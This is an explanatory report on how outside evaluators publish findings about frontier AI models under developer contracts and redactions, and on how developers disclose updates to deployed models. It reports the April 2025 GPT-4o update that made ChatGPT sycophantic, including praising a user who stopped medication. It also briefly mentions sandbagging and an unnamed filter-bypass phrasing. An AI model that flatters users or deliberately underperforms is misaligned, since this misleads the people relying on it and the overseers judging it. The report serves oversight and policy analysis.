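A developer with a right of approval hardly needs the other powers, since it can withhold approval until the evaluator cuts or postpones whatever the developer dislikes. The evaluator's right to disclose redactions is a small concession for the developer, but without it readers can't tell a complete report from one missing its main finding.

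### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, because the evaluator is a "Supplier" in some places and a "Researcher" in others.

The first excerpt lets evaluators use their results for research, academic publication and teaching, on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, and it must not disclose confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand. The evaluator must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. This last condition is the strictest, because it applies even to a paper with nothing confidential in it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the review to those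 grounds or set a deadline for it. A check for accuracy can also turn into an argument about interpretation, such as whether a model scored low deliberately or just failed.

The same excerpt treats OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" and their outputs as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition includes individual versions and snapshots, so releasing one version of a model doesn't allow an evaluator to discuss the others.

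The second excerpt defines confidential information much more broadly, to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator under this clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts.

The duty of secrecy in the third excerpt ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that OpenAI has made available to everyone. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires.

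Suppose a researcher under this third excerpt tests three versions of a model in July, and OpenAI releases one of them in August:

| Version tested | Publishing in July | Publishing in September |
|---|---|---|
| The version released in August | Needs approval | Presumably needs no approval |
| An early checkpoint that OpenAI never releases | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| A helpful-only version that OpenAI never releases | Needs approval | Needs approval |

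OpenAI therefore keeps control longest over some of the most informative results, those from early checkpoints and helpful-only versions. Two years is also a long wait. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by the following June.

The July column matters most if the evaluator finds something alarming. Nothing in the excerpts lets an evaluator warn a regulator, a biosecurity expert or the public on its own initiative before the launch. A contract could easily make an exception for warning a named government body about findings above an agreed level of severity.

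OpenAI has approved several reports under terms like these, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Sato, commenting for METR in an online discussion, said the GPT-5 report was missing details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. In that case, OpenAI seems to have used its approval power sparingly. But published reports are a biased sample, because an evaluator who failed to get approval would have no report to show and might not be free to say so.

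### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In a footnote to its report, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge conclusions about safety. METR wrote that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone.

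According to the same footnote, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But its judgement of Sol's abilities relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores had been alarming and OpenAI had kept them secret, METR might have had to publish its inconclusive test results without giving the real reason for its concern.

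METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as reliable formal oversight. It still supported the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should operate without the extra friction of formal oversight. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but a company has the most reason to insist on the written contract when it faces a damaging finding, which is when the evaluator most needs the informal understanding to hold.

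### The terms of autumn 2026

The embedded evaluators who began work in autumn 2026 got better terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions, and its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI lets its evaluators publish independently but can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The details vary between evaluators, as the terms for Apollo, which Mowshowitz quotes, and for Transluce show:

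| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can tell readers about it | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
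| Special restriction | None announced | No information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The METR column describes the November assessment, which began in August, two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. The terms for later reports may differ somewhat.

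OpenAI has accepted that it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. This principle is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding will often depend on evidence that really is confidential. Apollo's right to explain the effect of the redactions gives it more protection. If OpenAI removed the only evidence for a claim, Apollo could at least warn readers that they could not check it.

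Transluce says OpenAI can "request" redactions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides any final appeal, so nobody outside the OpenAI organisation settles a disagreement, although the word "request" might suggest that an evaluator can refuse. Transluce will also give the committee its complete findings, which matters because its public report can't include results from internal-only models, the ones the public already knows least about.

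### Apollo's rule on employees' statements

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct, or look for independent evidence, such as the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and the logs are inconclusive, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

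The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and describe systems they don't work on, and a company should have a chance to correct a mistake before it appears in a report. The rule also seems to do little harm when a technical record exists.

It works much less well for claims about how people behave. If the engineer says that a manager discouraged colleagues from raising a safety concern, there may be no log to check, and the manager's employer decides whether to attest to the claim. A better rule would let Apollo publish an anonymous account if several employees gave it separately, with OpenAI's response beside it. Journalists and accident investigators routinely work with such statements, and readers can decide how much weight to give them.

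### When a delay is reasonable

Delaying publication is easiest to justify when a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit. In its September principles, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before publication, and security researchers commonly give software companies a fixed period to do the same. The delay should end on a set date even if the company hasn't finished the repair, because otherwise a slow company can keep a report secret for longer than a quick one.

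The same reasoning doesn't apply to a finding that a company's tests are weak or its risk estimate is too low. Publishing it helps attackers very little, and customers or officials may need it before the next release. A contract can let the evaluator publish its general conclusions immediately and withhold only the exploitable details.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment was a hard test of publication terms because it examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which both regulators and competitors would like to know.

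Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, as well as forecasts of a future model's metrics. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

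Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade clearly. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests:

| Basis | Current rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate |
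|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, twelve months bring as much progress as about 23 months did before. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

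METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

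### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but even this was difficult because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

The public still learned something from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The assessment's data on internal models made that argument hard to defend. Testing a single model before its release would not have provided this comparison.

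Readers lost the most on the question of whether acceleration would continue. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Readers can recalculate the benchmark trend and disagree with METR about it, but they can only accept or reject METR's word on bottlenecks, which bear more directly on future risk. METR acknowledged, in a passage that Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

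Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor could use data on which parts of research gain most from AI to decide where to spend its money.

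This reason also suits Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and that its chief executive had recently urged the industry to slow down. There is no evidence that either fact influenced the redactions. But only METR and Anthropic know what the redacted passages contain, so nobody else can judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

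### An estimate just below two

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this.

The private version, which METR had read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

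Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in all these estimates, and readers of the public version couldn't know how close the figure was. (The August figure compares Anthropic's research with how fast it would go without AI, whereas METR's November estimate compares recent progress with earlier progress. The two results are similar, but they don't measure the same thing.)

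METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish both opinions, and it described every redaction that was important to those opinions.

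In this case the developer's own report gave the misleading impression, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed it. Evaluators should therefore ask for the right to compare a developer's public and private versions and to publish any important difference. Anthropic set a precedent when it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

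The correction also took about twelve weeks to appear after the risk report, roughly as long as METR's criticism of the February report had taken. In 2025 Anthropic had published METR's review alongside its own report. This is much better for readers, but it requires the developer to finish a draft early and wait.

### The case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest case for publishing more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity, six weeks before the November assessment came out. Cotra argues that it is too early to concentrate on auditing and verification, because auditors need precise claims and agreed methods, and AI developers' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should instead work like scientists and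 publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

Cotra expects three benefits. Developers would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less from rapid development than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

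Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. For example, METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face had an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as the report's authors.

### The case for trusted judgement

The alternative is to let a few trusted people see everything and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors. METR also values developers' ability to share technical details with an evaluator in confidence. If everything an evaluator saw had to become public, developers would show evaluators less, and METR might never have seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Its conclusions would then have rested on less evidence, although readers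 could have checked all of it.

Financial auditors already work in roughly this way, examining confidential accounts and publishing a short opinion, which investors accept without seeing the invoices. Investors can do this because accountants share detailed standards and a bad audit can lead to penalties. Cotra argues that nobody has such standards for the risk of losing control of AI. The November assessment supports this, since METR's team was not unanimous and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Other experts would have been especially useful there, but they couldn't see that evidence.

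The two positions conflict less over some kinds of evidence than others. If a developer finds a better way to monitor its models, a competitor that copies it makes the public safer, so the first of Cotra's benefits applies in full. But a competitor that learns from a developer which research tasks AI speeds up most may develop more powerful models sooner. Developers should therefore need a much better reason to redact their safety practices than their research methods.

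A contract can also allow a limited group to read findings that are withheld from the public. Transluce's complete findings will go to a board committee, and a developer could also show a full report to a second evaluator or a government institute. The second evaluator could then say publicly whether it agreed with the first one's conclusions and whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material.

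Commercial secrets also lose value with age. Under OpenAI's third excerpt, most confidentiality already ends after two years. A developer could promise to reconsider each commercial redaction after twelve months, or as soon as a rival publishes something similar. If Anthropic had made that promise in November 2026, outside researchers could expect to check at least some of METR's reasoning by the end of 2027. That would be too late to influence decisions about the models METR studied, but it would show whether the public had been right to trust METR's private judgement.

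## Deciding which changes to a deployed model to announce

If a developer announces every change to a released model, readers will miss the changes that affect them. But developers can misjudge which changes matter, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

### What can change under the same name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, divide changes to a deployed model into three groups. Some alter the model itself, and others alter the system around it, such as its instructions and filters. The rest concern where people use it, since a chatbot may run a different version from the API or switch models partway through a conversation. Legal duties mostly apply to the model, although many changes happen around it.

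The examples below come from their paper and from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Part | Possible effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training changes abilities, tone or refusals | OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o |
| System prompt | New instructions change the tone at once, without retraining | In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks questions the model used to answer | Microsoft's Azure adds a filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks |
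| Routing | A different model answers | In October 2025 OpenAI said it would send some conversations with distressed users to GPT-5 Instant |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights more coarsely saves computing power but can cost accuracy | Together AI states the precision at which it runs gpt-oss-120b, and Groq does not |
| Reasoning time | Answers arrive faster but may be worse | In January 2026 OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking |
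| Tools and memory | The model can do or remember different things | In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, an editing tool, from GPT-5.5 Instant |

Aliases can hide many such changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

Companies announce new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight kept a public changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) used it to describe changes in how existing versions behave. Two companies flagged changes relevant to safety. One person scored the companies, though a co-author checked the evidence.

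### Why people need notice

People learn from experience when to trust a model. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that this experience can mislead them after the model changes. A programmer who stopped checking a model's database code because it was always right will probably not start checking again after an update. People also grow attached to particular versions. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set the date, users complained that the replacement was worse. The announcement didn't prevent their loss, but it let them know what had changed.

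Researchers who repeat an experiment and get a different result need to know whether the model changed in between. Setting the temperature to zero makes one version's answers more consistent, but the provider can still replace that version.

An update can also make safety test results out of date, and readers need to know which ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the company's API offers dated snapshots. According to Abraham and Bucknall, OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot it tested. If OpenAI announced that one snapshot had changed, readers would therefore be unsure which results still applied.

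Notices can help people trace a fault, too. For about six weeks in spring 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes this to three unrelated changes, none of which affected the models' weights or the API:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the program could appear frozen while the model was thinking. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
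- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, as Willison (2026) relates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the models to write no more than 25 words between uses of a tool, according to LeadDev. This made their code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

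Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. A user who knew about the 26 March change to how Anthropic stored old reasoning would have had good reason to suspect it when Claude became forgetful that week.

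### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

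An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model produces an honest answer and a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

At 20%, training favours honesty. At 40% it favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers the honest answer.

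The new version passed OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, and users liked it in an A/B test, which compares versions on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that these users were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

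OpenAI also had staff try the model by hand, and some of them thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally asking for a delay. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

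OpenAI released the update to everyone between 24 and 25 April. It later said that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But Sam Altman did post about it on X, and the release notes have an entry dated 25 April that mentions memory, problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The Decoder summarised these points in *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying'* (2025) but complained that there was no official changelog.

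The notice users received didn't warn them about flattery, and OpenAI could hardly have warned them, since it hadn't measured the problem. But it could have said that it had begun training on users' ratings, which might have prompted critics to look for flattery sooner. OpenAI explained this change in training a week later, and Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before.

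Users noticed the flattery at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a more worrying case, in which ChatGPT congratulated a user who reported stopping their medication.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, and free users got the old version back first.

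Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the rollback, described the restored version to users only as having "more balanced behavior".

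Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. People used several versions of ChatGPT over that spring and summer, so these cases provide little evidence about the few days when the April update was live. But they are still a good reason to treat a change in a chatbot's personality as seriously as a change in its abilities.

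### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

On 2 May OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain each update's known limitations. Later in the same article it said only that it would "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. Its release notes since then show a mixed record:

| Change | What OpenAI told users |
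|---|---|
| May 2025: GPT-4o's instructions for generating images | It announced this minor change |
| June 2025: an o4-mini snapshot meant to improve the length of answers | It first mentioned the snapshot when withdrawing it, less than a week after deployment, because of an increase in content flags |
| June 2025: Advanced Voice | It announced the update and listed limitations, such as occasional unintended sounds |
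| 10 January 2026: less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | It listed the change on 4 February, 25 days later |
| 22 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Instant's personality | It announced the change the same day |
| 24 June 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant's conversational style | It announced the change in the general ChatGPT notes but left it out of the model notes |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* call GPT-5.5 Instant the company's most-used model in ChatGPT, so anyone who followed only the model notes missed an important update. The January cut in thinking time is harder to excuse. OpenAI lowered one of the three settings by accident, but it lowered the other two deliberately and could have announced those changes at the time.

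OpenAI has broadly kept its promise to announce updates, at least for the changes that outsiders know about, since the release notes can't show how many it never mentioned. It has done worse at disclosing limitations. Its 2026 notices for the Instant models describe improvements such as a more natural tone but rarely mention anything that might have got worse, though the May notice did tell users that they would lose canvas.

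### Reasons not to announce everything

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every change would overload them with information they can't use. In ChatGPT's release notes for October 2026, for example, an update to GPT-6 Pro appears among entries on virtual clothes fitting and a new way to pay in Vietnam. The risk of overload is a good reason to send people fewer alerts and to keep model changes in a separate list, but it's a weak reason to leave changes out of that list, because nobody has to read it until something goes wrong.

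Subtle changes are also hard to describe. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. But a company knows when it has deliberately changed a model and which part it changed. It can publish those facts immediately and describe the effects as it learns about them.

Some details could help attackers or rivals, such as a filter bypass that the developer hasn't fully fixed or an effective mix of reward signals. The developer can still say that a filter has changed or that the model now disagrees with users more often. Attackers can discover a stricter filter by testing it, but ordinary users may never learn why they stopped getting answers.

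Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to resist fixed rules because such rules cost money to follow, make companies easier to audit and reduce the flexibility of silent updates. Flexibility matters most in an emergency, when waiting to give notice could prolong the harm. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night without announcing it first. A developer can explain an urgent fix afterwards.

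### A test for announcing changes

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a numerical rule. The developer chooses *n* measures that matter to the people using the system, and records them at launch and after every update. It then calculates how far the system has moved since launch, for example by adding up the differences:

Δ = |m₁(now) − m₁(launch)| + … + |mₙ(now) − mₙ(launch)|

If Δ is greater than a chosen threshold, the developer tells users.

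Suppose a chatbot agrees with 10% of users' false statements at launch, and three updates each raise this by 2 percentage points and change nothing else. With a threshold of 5 points, the third update triggers a notice because the total change since launch has reached 6 points. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one would see three changes of 2 points and announce none of them.

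Once the measures cross the threshold, even a trivial update triggers another notice unless they move back towards their old values. The developer can avoid this by measuring change from the last version it announced. A more serious weakness is that the rule can't detect changes in anything the developer doesn't measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the April update might have stayed below the threshold.

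*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* instead sorts updates by type, and would simplify or waive risk assessments for minor performance improvements and developer tools. Sorting by type is quick, but it depends on what the developer expects an update to do. For example, OpenAI meant its o4-mini snapshot to improve answer length, but then saw more content flags. The article partly addresses this problem by recommending standard public documentation for all model changes.

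Abraham and Bucknall would also require developers to log changes to parts such as the system prompt, filters and routing within a fixed period. This needs no measurement or prediction. By combining the three proposals, a developer could ask these questions about every change:

| Question | If so, whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed that could affect answers? | The public, in a dated log | The same day |
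| Might people need to rely on the model differently? | Affected users and customers, directly | Before a planned change, or as soon as the developer finds out |
| Could the change weaken a safeguard or undermine a published safety result? | Evaluators and regulators, as well as the public | Before a planned release, with time to repeat tests |

The second question needs the most judgement. The developer should answer yes if any important measure has crossed its threshold, even for only one group of users, if people testing the model by hand notice a clear difference, or if the update removes a tool or lowers a default setting. By this standard, the testers' unease about the April GPT-4o update would have been enough to require a direct notice.

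### Three example changes

Suppose a provider rounds a model's weights more coarsely to save money, and the model's average test score falls by half a point. The provider should log the new precision, and Together AI's disclosures show that this is practical. It should also repeat some safety tests, because refusals may have changed. Most users don't need an alert, but people who use the model in Hindi do if its answers in Hindi have become much worse, even though the average score has hardly moved.

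Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or keep monitoring. After hospitals update their scanners, the provider retrains the system on newer cases. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who have used the system for eight months may misread the new recommendations.

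A changelog won't help a doctor who has only minutes to decide. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner inside the program, saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with a link to a comparison. Auditors would get a fuller record. The provider should tell the hospital before the update goes live, so that the hospital can brief the night staff. Otherwise, the system might wrongly advise monitoring and a patient might deteriorate. The provider could then show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital could show that it trained its staff, but neither could show that the doctor knew about the change.

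Suppose a developer learns that a certain phrasing gets dangerous biological advice past its chatbot's filter. It should tighten the filter without waiting to give notice. It can record in its public log the same day that the biology filter has changed, without revealing the phrasing. It should give evaluators and regulators the details in confidence, because earlier tests may have made the filter look safer than it was. If the stricter filter also blocks ordinary questions about viruses, the developer should tell the biologists who use the model, because they might otherwise spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

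## Writing update notices and keeping old versions available

A developer announcing a model update needs to tell readers which version changed and how the model's behaviour differs, so that they can act on the notice. Some readers will also want to compare the new version with the old one, or switch back, which they can do only while the developer keeps the old version running.

### What a notice should contain

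A useful notice includes:

- the exact identifiers of the old and new versions
- the date of the change, so that users can tell which of their results came before it
- what the developer changed, such as the weights, the system prompt or a filter
- the effects the developer expects
- the results of the same tests on both versions
- known regressions, meaning anything that has got worse
- how to go back to the old version, and until when

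Developers seldom provide all of this. OpenAI's *Changelog* for its API has one entry from 25 September 2026 about a fault in how two models processed images, and another from 7 October about "chat-latest", an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT. They differ a good deal:

| | 25 September | 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only the alias |
| What changed | OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding | Not stated |
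| Expected effects | Better results on visual tasks, including computer use | Unspecified "improvements" |
| Tests before and after | None | None |
| Known regressions | None listed | None listed |
| How to go back | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The September entry is incomplete, but customers can act on it. OpenAI wrote, "we recommend rerunning your evaluations and retrying workflows affected by the issue". It had released both models on 22 September, so a researcher could also work out that any image results from the first three days were suspect.

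OpenAI's October entry begins, "Updated the chat-latest snapshot, which points to the latest model available in ChatGPT". Readers learn that something changed but not what, and OpenAI confusingly calls an alias a snapshot. It used almost the same words in June and August. However, it does warn developers that the model behind this alias will keep changing, and recommends other models for finished products.

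Anthropic can be just as vague. The entry for Claude Fable 5.1 in the *Release notes* for its apps describes it and its sister model as the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work, and refers readers to a blog post for everything else.

Developers more often publish before-and-after results in the system card for a new model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied compared safety results across versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, lists changes in refusal rates and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro. xAI used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Anthropic says in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

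When a developer updates a model, it could add a dated addendum to the model card, listing which tests it has repeated and which results still come from the old version. Without one, readers may assume that every result in the card applies to the current model.

### Why researchers should not cite an alias

Suppose a researcher tests a model through the alias "chat-latest" on 1,000 questions in September 2026 and publishes the score. A second researcher repeats the test in November and gets a lower score. The drop could come from the model's change on 7 October or from a mistake by either researcher. They can't find out which by rerunning the September model, because the changelog doesn't identify it and the alias no longer points to it.

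The first researcher should have used a snapshot where one was available, and recorded its full name, the provider, the settings and the dates of the runs. That is harder than it sounds, because naming rules differ between companies and change over time:

- At OpenAI, the alias "gpt-5.6" leads to "gpt-5.6-sol", one of three models in that family.
- At Google, according to Abraham and Bucknall, the automatically updated alias of a Gemini model always leads to the latest stable version.
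- At Anthropic, aliases used to move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Since the 4.6 generation, however, a name without a date has itself been a fixed snapshot (Anthropic gives "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example).

A reader who finds "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-6" in the same paper therefore has to know that only the second is the name of a snapshot. Developers could prevent this confusion by publishing a dated list of the snapshots each alias has pointed to, but only two of the nine companies published even a central list of where their aliases point now. Researchers who study chatbots have even less information, because none of the seven companies that ran both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. These researchers can only record the date and save the answers.

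Results can vary even when researchers use the same snapshot. Anthropic says that the weights behind each name stay the same, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. A repeated experiment may also give different answers by chance. Researchers used to reduce this variation by setting the temperature to zero, but OpenAI doesn't let customers choose a temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Researchers who use these models have to run each question several times and report how much the answers vary.

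Replicate, a company that hosts models, offers the strongest form of snapshot that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the version's files. Changing the files changes the hash, so a researcher who recorded it can later request that exact version. A developer that keeps its model files secret could publish hashes too. Outsiders couldn't compute the hash themselves, but the developer would have to lie about it to hide a change, instead of just staying silent.

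### How much notice users get before retirement

Developers retire old models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models in its API and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It also publishes the earliest expected retirement date for each active model. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, that date is 1 September 2027.

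The actual notice periods vary widely:

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
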